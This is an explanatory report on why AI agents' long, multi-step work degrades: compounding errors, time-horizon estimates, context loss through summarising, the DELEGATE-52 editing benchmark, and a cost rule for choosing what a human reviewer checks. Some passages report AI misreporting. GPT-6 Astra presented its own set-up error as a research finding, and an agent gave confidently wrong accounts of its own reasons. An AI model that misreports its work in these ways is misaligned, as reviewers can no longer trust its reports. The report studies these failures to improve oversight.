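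All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The leading models of late 2026 reason before they answer, so the effect found in the running-sum task is probably less common in current agents than the headline result suggests. A similar effect does occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read through failed runs on three agent benchmarks and found that agents had repeated or built on their earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). One shopping agent got stuck rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These percentages are rough, because deciding where such a run first went wrong takes judgement and there was no error-free history for comparison.

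The reasoning result shows that a reasoning model can avoid becoming more error-prone after a mistake, but not that it will detect the mistake. In the running-sum task, a turn counts as correct if its answer follows from the previous total, even when that total is wrong.

### How a set-up error becomes a finding

By that standard, every step after the unit conversion in the memo is correct, but the mistake became harder to see. In the table of companies, it is still a number beside a company's name that someone could check against the filing. The regional total of 2,050 no longer shows individual companies, and the recommendation contains no number, only "the North". If the agent had also used the region's average to estimate figures for companies that report nothing, the error would have spread to those figures too.

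Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra mistook its own set-up error for a finding. The error was in the token budget, which caps how much text a model can produce. Tokens are short pieces of text, and a reasoning model can use many of them on its working. The example shows that an error can change in kind as well as in size, in this case from a wrong setting to a claim about the world.

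This could happen without an obvious error in any later step. Runs that returned no answer are easy to count, and the 22% figure may be accurate, but it measures the wrong thing.

Kelly and colleagues faced the same problem and handled it better. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached its output limit before answering in 2% of its runs. They recorded these cases, along with refusals and technical faults, separately from wrong answers, and calculated that counting them all as correct would raise the model's score for consistent accuracy only from 41.6% to 45.6%, so most of its failures were real. METR also checks that a model had enough tokens before accepting a set of results. GPT-6 Astra could have tested its own finding by raising the limit and running the failed cases again, and the finding would not have held if those runs had produced answers.

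The memo could go wrong in the same way. Suppose four filings give electricity use in a scanned image that the agent cannot read, and it enters zero for each. If all four companies are in the East, the agent might write that demand there is surprisingly low and even offer a reason for it. When an unexpected result coincides with missing data, the missing data may be the only cause.

### Time horizons and reliability in late 2026

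The most widely used measure of how far agents can get is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task an agent can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not the time the agent itself spends working. In March 2025 the longest horizon at a 50% success rate was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues put the figure for public models in November 2026 at up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

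A reviewer needs to know what length of task an agent can complete at success rates far above 50%, and estimating this from its 50% horizon requires an assumption about how success falls with task length. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed the simplest assumption, that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would take. This is the p^n model with minutes in place of steps. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR measured horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord's assumption gives 19 minutes at 80%, which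 is close given how noisy the data are.

Ord has since changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he accepts a reanalysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. The chance of success on a task of length t is then exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the scale and k determines whether the risk of failure per minute changes. If k is 1 the risk is constant, and if it is below 1 the risk falls as the task goes on. Every AI model tested had a k below 1, with most near 0.6, and humans had a k of about 0.37. Agents do better than the constant-risk model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

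Sinha and colleagues, who found that models got worse as they went along, followed a single task from turn to turn. METR's data compare separate tasks of different lengths and record whether the agent succeeded at the end, so the two results may not conflict. If an agent can do some kinds of task and not others, as GPT-5's results suggest, pooling the tasks produces a falling risk even if the agent never becomes more careful. Forethought's essay raises the same possibility for the human results, which pool people of different ability.

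The choice of curve matters a great deal for the memo. METR would count extracting data from 40 filings as a short task done 40 times, not as one long task, because someone could split the work among 40 people. Say each filing takes a person four minutes, and the agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The agent has a 93% chance of getting all 40 right if the risk is constant, but only a 47% chance if k is 0.6. Both calculations assume that results from software tasks carry over to reading company filings, and that the 40 results are independent. They still show how little one can infer about a four-minute job from a 27-hour horizon.

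METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as the Weibull's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull, but his main conclusion is that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them. It says that measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Some evidence suggests that short tasks are riskier than the constant-risk model implies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Difficulty for the AI hardly changed across tasks of two to 30 minutes, so an agent's horizon can grow from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although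 both are tenfold increases. The result also suggests that a two-minute task may be nearly as likely to go wrong as a 30-minute one.

Even the 50% horizons are approximate, and the evidence for rapid improvement is much firmer than the evidence for any particular number of hours. In March, METR (2026) estimated that allowing for errors in the human times might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, and could not rule out a cut of 60% or none at all. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into anything from 12 to 62.

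Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be marked by a computer. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is criticising extrapolations from METR's chart more than METR's own measurements, and research at an AI company is unusually hard. Still, anyone using a published horizon to decide how closely to review a memo should expect it to overstate what the agent can do.

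*Humanity's First Exam* covers the other end of the scale, with questions that typically take people about a minute. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers in a set had to be correct. These figures overstate the risk in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. The ranking of weaknesses is more useful, with misread images accounting for about 73% of wrong answers. The top nine models scored between 83% and 97% for consistent accuracy on question sets without images, and between 64% and 89% on sets with them.

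An agent's reliability also depends on its settings. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's consistent accuracy was 97.5% at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low effort, so a company that turns the effort down to save money may get a much less reliable agent from the same model. With images, high effort raised consistent accuracy by only three percentage points.

People also make mistakes. The volunteers who tried one question from each set, with no calculator or other tools, got 91% right. In the larger pool of questions from which Kelly and colleagues chose the final set, people did worst on mathematics and logic and best on images, while the models did the reverse. So if a company's filing shows its electricity use only in a bar chart, a person who reads the chart is checking the agent on the kind of task it does worst.

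## How long inputs and repeated edits degrade the work

An agent can do worse on a long job, even when no step is hard, because its context grows and collects irrelevant files and outdated notes. Errors can also carry over from one edit to the next, because each edit starts from the previous version of the document. Starting a new session clears the context but doesn't correct a wrong number already in the document's tables.

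### Long inputs and scattered instructions

Context degradation is the loss of accuracy as a context grows or fills with irrelevant or wrong material. The usual test for it hides a sentence in a long text and asks a question about it. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models with looser matches between question and sentence. It kept both the same while adding surrounding text, so any drop in accuracy had to come from length. The better models did well on short inputs, even with loose matches, but accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the match was loose. The position of the sentence made no notable difference. Many people had assumed that models read long inputs as reliably as short ones because models score almost perfectly on the test when the question and the sentence share their wording.

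Chroma also added near-misses. One question asked for the best writing advice someone had received from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. The near-misses gave different advice from other people, such as a college professor or a high school classmate. One near-miss lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. Claude models often replied that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. In the electricity memo, a company's filing from the previous year is a near-miss because it has the right company and heading but the wrong number.

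Chroma builds search tools that select text for models to read, so it benefits if long inputs look risky. But it published its code, and the design is simple enough for others to repeat.

Models also do worse when instructions arrive piece by piece. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, either with full instructions at the start or with the details spread over several messages. Spreading the details lowered performance by 39% on average. The models became somewhat less capable and much less reliable, and they tended not to recover after a mistake.

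Researchers disagree about why models perform worse when instructions are spread over several messages. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a gap between what the user means and what the model takes them to mean, and they reduced the drop in performance by addressing that gap. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to handle scattered instructions as they would handle complete ones. The models regained 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, which suggests they already had the ability. The same paper reports that leading models still had the problem in May 2026. Whichever explanation is right, an analyst who gives the reporting year in her first message and the definition of "region" in her fourth takes a risk that she could avoid by writing one complete brief.

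The two 2025 studies tested models that are now old, so the size of the drops they measured should not be assumed to hold for current agents. Sinha and colleagues had already found that length alone barely affected the largest models in their running-sum task. But developers still treat long contexts as a hazard. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agent systems routinely shorten their contexts well before they are full, to avoid the decline.

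The number of messages may also matter less than the amount of data the agent handles. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by examining a commercial travel-search agent with real supplier data. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, and the researchers work for the company that operates the agent. If the pattern holds elsewhere, giving an agent a 40-row table all at once is riskier than having a long conversation about three rows.

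### What a summary leaves out

An agent that works for hours produces more text than its context can hold. Most systems deal with this through compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the agent continues from the summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) lists two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, among the systems that do this.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) expresses the process as a simple rule. Let z be the context after the latest step, |z| its length, B the budget and C the summariser. The agent's next context is then

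- z, if |z| ≤ B
- C(z), if |z| > B.

Once a summary replaces an agent's earlier history, the summary is the only record of that history the agent has. Some systems reduce the loss. In *CompactionRL* (2026), for example, the agent also keeps its last few steps word for word. But long jobs need several rounds of this summarising, or compaction, and as *RECAP* (2026) describes, each new summary covers the previous summary and what has happened since. A detail from the first hour may therefore have to survive four or five rounds.

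*You don't need long context* (2026) illustrates why some loss is unavoidable with an agent that must remember a series of coin tosses. A series of n tosses has 2^n possible results, but a summary limited to b bits can take at most 2^b forms. If n is larger than b, at least two different series must share the same summary, and the agent can't tell which one occurred. Real histories contain plenty of repetition that a summary can safely drop, so the practical question is whether it drops the right things.

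The summariser has to guess what will matter later. Suppose at step 6 the agent notices that one company's electricity figure includes a factory the company has since sold, and notes that the figure needs adjusting at the modelling stage. A compaction after step 9 reduces this to "extracted and converted electricity use for 40 companies". At step 13 the agent uses the unadjusted figure, and nothing in its context suggests a problem. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that summaries also tend to lose provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and which decisions depended on it. Without that record, an agent that doubts a figure may not know which page to reopen.

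Summaries can also add errors. If the agent guessed in passing that a company's sites are all in the North, the summary may record the guess as a fact. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* proposes checking every entry in a new summary and removing reasoning not based on tool results or previously accepted memory. This would catch the guess about the sites but probably not the 900 gigawatt-hours, because the number 900 appears in the filing.

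A summary can also go out of date when the analysis changes. Suppose the analyst finds the terajoule mistake and changes the entry in the table to 250. The agent's summary, written before the correction, still has the North leading with 2,050 gigawatt-hours. If she then asks for a shorter opening paragraph, the agent may write it from the summary and put the old ranking back into the memo.

*T1* (2026), a report on training an agent to use a computer's command line, describes a failure of compaction. The requested summaries did not fit the context budget, so 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, and the system fell back on a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limit, but the system kept producing results and scores as usual. A reviewer can look for repeated work in a trace, since an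 agent that opens the same filing three times may have lost its notes from the first two.

An agent doesn't need to keep everything in its context. *You don't need long context* reports that agents could complete long tasks without doing so. The full history can sit in a file where the agent can look up old results, and the reviewer needs that file too.

### How DELEGATE-52 measures damage to a document

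Repeated edits can degrade a document even without a long conversation. In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft released DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that measures how much of a document survives when someone repeatedly asks a model to edit it. It covers 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, Python programs, crystallography files and music notation. The documents are real, mostly from public code repositories, and are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long.

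Marking thousands of edited documents by hand would be very expensive, so the researchers wrote the edits in pairs, where the first instruction changes the document and the second reverses the change. A perfect model would end up with the original, so the original can serve as the answer key. The instructions don't include any warning that a reversal is coming. A relay consists of ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, and uses five to ten different pairs of edits.

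The reconstruction score measures how much of the original is left. For each kind of document, the researchers wrote a program that compares the contents with the original and gives a score from 0 to 100, ignoring harmless differences such as extra spaces. They tested the programs by deleting parts of documents, and required that removing a fifth of the parts lower the score to 80 or less.

A simplified ledger with 100 entries, each worth one point, shows how this works.

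| Stage | Entries present | Entries correct | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original ledger | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Split by expense category and merged again; four entries vanish and two amounts change | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| Converted to euros and back without a mistake | 96 | 94 | 94 |
| Grouped by supplier and put back in date order; 15 amounts end up beside the wrong entry | 96 | 79 | 79 |

The second round trip introduced no errors, but the score stayed at 94 because the model could not recover entries that were already missing. The researchers divide the total loss into deletion and corruption, meaning entries that are present but wrong. Here the ledger has 96% of its entries, so deletion accounts for 4 points of the loss and corruption for the other 17.

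Every edit ran in a fresh session, where the model saw the current document, the instruction and some unrelated files, but no record of earlier edits. Earlier errors could reach the model only through the document, so neither a lengthening chat nor self-conditioning on mistakes in the conversation can explain the decline.

### What was left after 20 edits

The researchers tested 19 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with the highest score, 80.9. The table gives results for four OpenAI models, including results from two variations on the main experiment.

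| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, with tools | After 20, no unrelated files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 69.9 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 52.3 |

If GPT-5.4 had lost the same proportion on every round trip as it did on the first, it would have finished at about 56 (100 × 0.943^10). It did better partly because the edits repeat. When a relay used only one pair of edits throughout, final scores were about 20 points higher. A new kind of edit seems to bring new kinds of mistake, while repeating an old one brings fewer. Even so, the losses never stopped, and after 100 interactions GPT-5.4 was down to 58.7.

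Most of the damage to individual documents came from a few round trips, although the averages suggest a steady decline. The researchers call a drop of ten points or more in one round trip a critical failure, and these failures account for more than 80% of the loss for every model. By the end, 55% of GPT-5.4's relays and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had included at least one. Stronger models had critical failures later and less often, but were not noticeably better at avoiding small errors. So three clean revisions of a memo are weak evidence that the fourth will be clean, especially if it involves a different kind of edit.

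The type of damage also changes as models improve. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, which were among the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The rest was corruption, which is harder to catch with a quick check. A reviewer who counts the rows of a table will notice that two of 40 companies are missing, but not that three figures have changed.

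In tests of GPT-5.2 on single round trips, scores averaged 97.3 for scientific and engineering files and 89.9 for everyday documents. Repetitive, highly structured text held up best and ordinary prose worst. Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging it or sorting its contents into classes, were a little harder than edits to particular phrases. Average scores fell from 94.0 for edits that needed one operation to 82.6 for those that needed five. These results come from one model and the individual effects are small, but they are a reason to ask an agent to reorganise the memo and convert its units in separate requests.

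### Size, clutter and tools

To measure the effect of length, the researchers shortened 10,000-token documents to several lengths and gave GPT-5.4 the same edits at each one. After two interactions, the shortest documents, at 1,000 tokens, scored 97.3 and the longest 90.1. After 20, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. Each extra thousand tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. The ten-page electricity memo might be 6,000 tokens long, and documents of that size scored 72.3 by the end. A test with only one or two edits would have made long documents look much safer than they were.

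The unneeded files had a similar delayed effect. Each session included between 8,000 and 12,000 tokens of material on a related subject that the edit did not require. Removing it raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 after 20. When such material causes a mistake in one session, the mistake stays in the document, and the extra material in the next session can cause another. An analyst who asks for a revision to the memo should therefore be wary of attaching all 40 filings again.

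All four models finished with scores 3 to 9 points lower when they had tools to read, write and delete files and run Python programs than when they had none. They opened only about a fifth of the unrelated files, so being forced to read clutter does not explain the drop.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes software for AI agents, argued in a Hacker News discussion, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, that the results of this test reflect the tool set-up more than the models. A tool that writes a whole file still makes the model reproduce every line, including those it should leave alone. The models could have edited the files with a short program, but GPT-5.4 wrote them out directly in about half of cases.

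*datasette-agent-edit 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) describes better editing tools, which Anthropic designed for Claude. One replaces an exact piece of text and fails if that text appears more than once, and another inserts new text after a given line. To correct one entry in a 100-entry ledger, a model would write out only that entry, so the other 99 could not change by accident.

*PatchWrite* (2026) tested this idea on short scientific manuscripts with planted faults. The researchers supplied the correct repair, then either changed only the faulty line or rewrote the whole section. Both methods fixed the fault, but on a scale from 0 to 1 for preserving the surrounding content, changing one line scored 1.00 and rewriting the section scored 0.00. This shows that changing one line can preserve the surrounding content when the repair is right, but it provides little evidence of how often a model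 would choose the right repair.

Targeted tools would also help less with many of the edits in DELEGATE-52, such as splitting a ledger into categories, which no single replacement can do. A program that moves each row unchanged could do it safely if the model writes the program correctly and uses it. The objection therefore weakens the finding about tools, but someone who asks an agent to restructure a report still faces the problem.

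Image editing was far worse. In a small experiment with six photographs and nine image models, the best scores after 20 interactions were around 30. The experiment didn't test charts, and its scoring method was different, but it would be sensible to have an agent redraw the memo's charts from the data instead of editing the images.

### Damage that a second model missed

The researchers also checked whether a general-purpose judge could replace their 52 scoring programs. They gave GPT-5.4 the original and the restored document and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how well the meaning had survived. Across nearly 10,000 cases, the rank correlation between its ratings and the programs' scores was 0.63, where 1 means both ranked the documents in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

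Many of those cases were easy, because a document that has lost half its text is obviously damaged. Among documents whose length was within 20% of the original, the correlation fell to 0.47. Simple measures of how much text had changed reached about 0.40 on the same cases and cost nothing to run. The model tended to overrate documents that looked similar to the original but had serious errors. Part of the disagreement may come from mistakes in the scoring programs, which the researchers had to correct repeatedly while building the benchmark.

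*WordEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit Word documents, finds that comparing the visible text or a screenshot misses some failures. For example, an agent might replace an automatic cross-reference with typed text. The page would look the same until someone added a table and the typed number was no longer correct.

### How much of this applies to current agents

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the DELEGATE-52 benchmark as a stress test and diagnostic tool that does not measure whether a model completes its tasks or satisfies its users. It reports a loss of roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions for strong models, but less than 1% on average for Python code. It also says that the tool set-up was simplified and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checking loops, specialised tools and human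 oversight.

These are reasonable points, and the Python result shows that the problem varies. But Microsoft sells AI systems of this kind, and its notes contain no measurements of how much the extra safeguards help. A company that relies on these safeguards should ask the supplier to test them on the kind of documents the company uses.

The final scores probably exaggerate the damage in ordinary use, because few people ask for 20 sweeping changes to a document without looking at it in between. The test also used only reversible edits, and most real edits are not reversible. But the scores can miss mistakes, because about one step in six carried out only part of the instruction, and a half-finished change is easier to undo than a complete one. A low score also doesn't show whether the damage occurred while making an edit or while reversing it.

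The models tested are a bigger reason for caution. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 71.5 only 16 months later. GPT-5.4 was the newest model tested. GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would probably do better, but the published results can't show by how much. The distinction between deleting and corrupting may hold up longer than any of the scores, because it matched the difference between weak and strong models.

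*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026), a narrower test of slightly newer models, asked them to repair computer code and measured how much they changed beyond what the repair required. On its scale, where lower is better, GPT-5.5 scored 0.299 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.075. When told explicitly to keep changes small, they scored 0.159 and 0.059, and both also repaired slightly more of the code correctly.

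An analyst who asks an agent for a shorter opening paragraph might as well add that everything else should stay as it is, since this takes little effort. Even with that instruction, GPT-5.5 still made about half as many unnecessary changes as it did without it. If the analyst checked the figures in the first draft and the agent has revised the memo five times since, her check doesn't cover any figures that changed later. If she saved a copy of the first draft, she could find those changes by comparing it with the final version line by line.

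## Choosing which parts a person should check

A reviewer is unlikely to check everything in even a ten-page memo. Comparing the 40 electricity figures with the filings would take two hours and forty minutes, and she would still have to check the site locations, merged tables, estimates, charts and every claim in the text. If she has an hour, the value of her review depends mostly on what she chooses to check.

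### Why polish is a poor guide

Reviewers of human work choose what to check partly by looking for signs of carelessness. An analyst who rushed one section may leave an unlabelled column or a half-finished sentence there, and an experienced manager checks the nearby numbers more closely. An AI agent writes fluently even when it is wrong, so its reviewers lack these signs. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, argues that AI separates confidence from correctness, which makes it harder for accounting firms to find what needs scrutiny "precisely because the output looks excellent everywhere".

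Minor flaws left in an AI-generated analysis can distract a reviewer from more serious errors. The official who read Deloitte's footnotes before delivery found stray spaces in the links but did not ask whether the cited books existed.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science*, reports a 2023 experiment that measured polish and correctness separately. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after an introduction to writing good prompts. GPT-4 was then the most capable model available. About half of the consultants worked on a business problem that combined figures with interviews, which the researchers had chosen because it was beyond what GPT-4 could do well.

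| Group | Correct answers | Average rating for coherence | Time taken, compared with no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 84% | 5.86 | |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.90 | 18% less |
| GPT-4 and prompting advice | 60% | 7.33 | 30% less |

A reviewer who ranked the groups by the coherence of their answers would have put them in exactly the wrong order. The gap between the two AI groups is small enough that chance could explain it, so the table is weak evidence that prompting advice does harm. The gap between the two AI groups combined and the group without AI is much clearer, at 19 percentage points.

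The other consultants did 18 tasks involved in developing a new product, such as generating ideas and writing persuasively. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The researchers call the boundary between the tasks GPT-4 helped with and the one where it made the work worse a jagged frontier, because tasks that seem similarly difficult to people, as these did, can fall on opposite sides of it, even within one piece of work. The consultants could not easily tell where the boundary lay, although they did this kind of work for a living.

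The researchers picked a task that GPT-4 would do badly, and GPT-4 is now far behind the leading models, so the 19-point drop is not typical of AI use. The result about coherence is more likely to last, and so is the warning against using one's own sense of difficulty to predict where a model will fail.

The range of tasks that AI agents can do reliably also changes quickly. The Technology Policy Institute's *From Simple to Impossible* (2025) reported that even the best agents could not reliably gather data that people can fetch in under a minute. On the simplest of its tasks, though, the failure rate of Claude models had fallen from 76% to 4% in a year. A reviewer's list of an agent's errors should therefore record the model and the date, or she may spend her time checking for errors that newer models rarely make.

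### Where current models fall short

Epoch AI's tests of current models on its own work are good evidence because the graders already knew what acceptable work looked like. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

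The leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Many of the failures were errors of selection. Hong and colleagues report that the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. When they gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's charts and asked for a new one, it made a graph cluttered with too much information, while an Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra's mistake over the token budget, which it reported as a finding, also came from these tests.

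The leading models averaged 65%, but Hong and colleagues point out that these models may have met mostly the easier criteria, which would leave the harder part of the work to the reviewer. The average therefore does not mean that about two thirds of each job was finished.

A model's high benchmark scores are not a reason to check its work less. According to Hong, the two models that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores were among those that fell short of its employee standard in November.

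These were small tests at one organisation, and Epoch's staff were grading models that might replace them. Still, if a model has trouble choosing what to show, anyone who reads only its summary may miss something important. The electricity memo's summary, for example, could state the regional totals correctly but omit that six companies' figures are estimates, leaving that fact on page eight. A reviewer can test for this by noting what she would put in the summary before she reads the agent's version.

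Mollick writes that the unevenness of the newest models no longer comes down to simple errors or hallucinations, which makes it harder to describe. When he told Claude Fable 5.2 that its dull course on Auden should be beautiful, it produced a children's game in which the player rang bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out. Mollick is unsure how much of this was the model's weakness and how much was his failure to say what he wanted.

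A reviewer has to consider the consequences of an error as well as its likelihood. Converting units is a well-defined step that a leading model will nearly always get right, but the one conversion the agent got wrong in the memo changed the recommendation. A person reviewing the memo should therefore check the arithmetic as well as the judgement.

### How developers and accountants choose

Software developers were among the first professionals to review agents' work every day. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had been programming for at least seven years. The researchers let the developers explain what overseeing an agent meant to them, asked what they did before, during and after a run, and grouped the answers into themes.

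The developers did some of this work in advance by restricting what the agent could do, agreeing a plan with it and splitting the job into small pieces. They rarely watched it run. They mostly described reviewing its work afterwards, using four shortcuts they had developed. The table applies each shortcut to the memo.

| Developers' shortcut | Equivalent for the memo | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
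| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | Approve a plan that includes "convert all figures to gigawatt-hours" | The agent left one figure in terajoules |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the code is right | Confirm that the totals add up and the chart matches the table | The wrong figure passes both tests |
| Skim the output and the agent's explanations | Read the ten pages for anything odd | The paragraph about the North reads as well as the others |
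| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Accept its method for estimating missing figures | The method does not suit these companies |

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He reviewed every line, and they "looked legit" to him. But someone new to a language will miss mistakes that an expert would see, so even a careful review may catch little. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when they agreed, though agreement means less when the models share a weakness.

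Skimming the agent's explanations is also risky because they can be wrong. One developer estimated that his agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and it sounded so confident that he could not tell which explanations were wrong.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations for people with more output than they can read. That seems fair, but each shortcut works the same way whether the code is for a bank or a demonstration. The developers also varied their effort with the stakes, which is a better model for reviewing analysis. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on his understanding of it when making decisions. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design did not matter.

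The sample limits how far these findings extend. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most had generous AI budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents now take on much longer jobs, so a quick look at the result is less informative than it was in 2025.

Gaetano (2026) reports in *False info, real problems* that accountants tend to treat controlling hallucinations as a matter of governance first and technology second, with human review as an essential part. Schindler (2026) argues in *The most useful question about AI in audit* that an audit stays defensible if the firm knows which answers to hand back to a person. To choose those answers consistently, the firm needs a rule that different reviewers can apply to the same memo.

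### A rule for deciding what to check

Checking an item always costs time, but it saves time only if the item is wrong and the check finds the mistake. So a reviewer should check an item when

p × c × L > t

where p is the chance that the item is wrong, c is the catch rate of the check, L is the number of hours lost if the item goes out wrong, and t is the number of hours the check takes.

Suppose the memo's headline figure, the total for the North, has a 3% chance of being wrong, and a half-hour check would catch 80% of such errors. If an error went uncaught, the team would spend 40 hours withdrawing the board paper and redoing the analysis. The expected saving from the check is 0.03 × 0.8 × 40 = 0.96 hours. This is more than the half hour the check takes, so she should do it.

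A minor date in the text might have a 5% chance of being wrong. If correcting it later would take one hour, checking it now would save an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.04 hours, or 2.4 minutes. The check takes six minutes, so she should skip it, even though the date is more likely to be wrong than the headline figure.

The next table adds three more items. All the values are invented.

| Item | p | c | L (hours) | Expected saving (hours) | t (hours) | Check it? |
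| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total for the North | 0.03 | 0.8 | 40 | 0.96 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Minor date | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | No |
| Claim of spare grid capacity in the North | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Electricity figure for one small company | 0.03 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.07 | No |
| Method for estimating the six missing figures | 0.2 | 0.4 | 40 | 3.2 | 2 | Yes |

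Three of the checks are worth doing, but together they take two and three-quarter hours. If the reviewer has only one hour, she should start with the checks that save the most time per hour spent. Checking the grid claim saves 7.2 hours per hour spent and checking the northern total saves 1.9, so she should do those two and record in her sign-off that she did not check the estimating method.

L is often the hardest value to judge. One way to estimate it is to ask how wrong an item would have to be to change the recommendation. In the agent's version, the North leads the South by 2,050 gigawatt-hours to 1,800, so an error has to exceed 250 to reverse the ranking. If the agent mistook terajoules for gigawatt-hours, the entry has to be divided by 3.6, which reduces it by about 72%. Correcting a single northern entry can then reverse the ranking only if the entry is above 346 gigawatt-hours.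 The opposite mistake, dividing a figure that was already in gigawatt-hours, could understate demand in the South. A southern entry of only 97 could be enough to reverse the ranking, because the true figure would be about 349, which is 252 higher.

If six companies are above one of these thresholds, the reviewer can compare them all with their filings in 24 minutes, at four minutes each. That is within the half hour allowed for the headline figure. She would probably start with the company at 900, because it makes up 44% of the northern total, and find the error in the first filing she opened.

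The 40 hours include only the time needed to redo the work. If the company might buy land in the wrong region, L could be thousands of hours, and nearly every item that affects the ranking would be worth checking. If the company could not survive the loss, an average is the wrong basis for the decision, and it would be better to make the check compulsory.

A rule for choosing among items on the page can't select something that is missing, so the reviewer needs to check for omissions separately. She can add "is anything missing?" to her list as an item with its own values, and check it by comparing the memo with the original request. She should also look for checks that cover many items at once. For example, confirming that the agent merged the site table on the right column takes a few minutes and rules out one source of error in every regional total.

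### Estimating the chance of error

The best source for p is a log of past corrections. The reviewer records what kind of item each one she checks is, which model produced it and whether it was wrong. The log has to include the items that were right, because calculating an error rate requires the total number of items checked.

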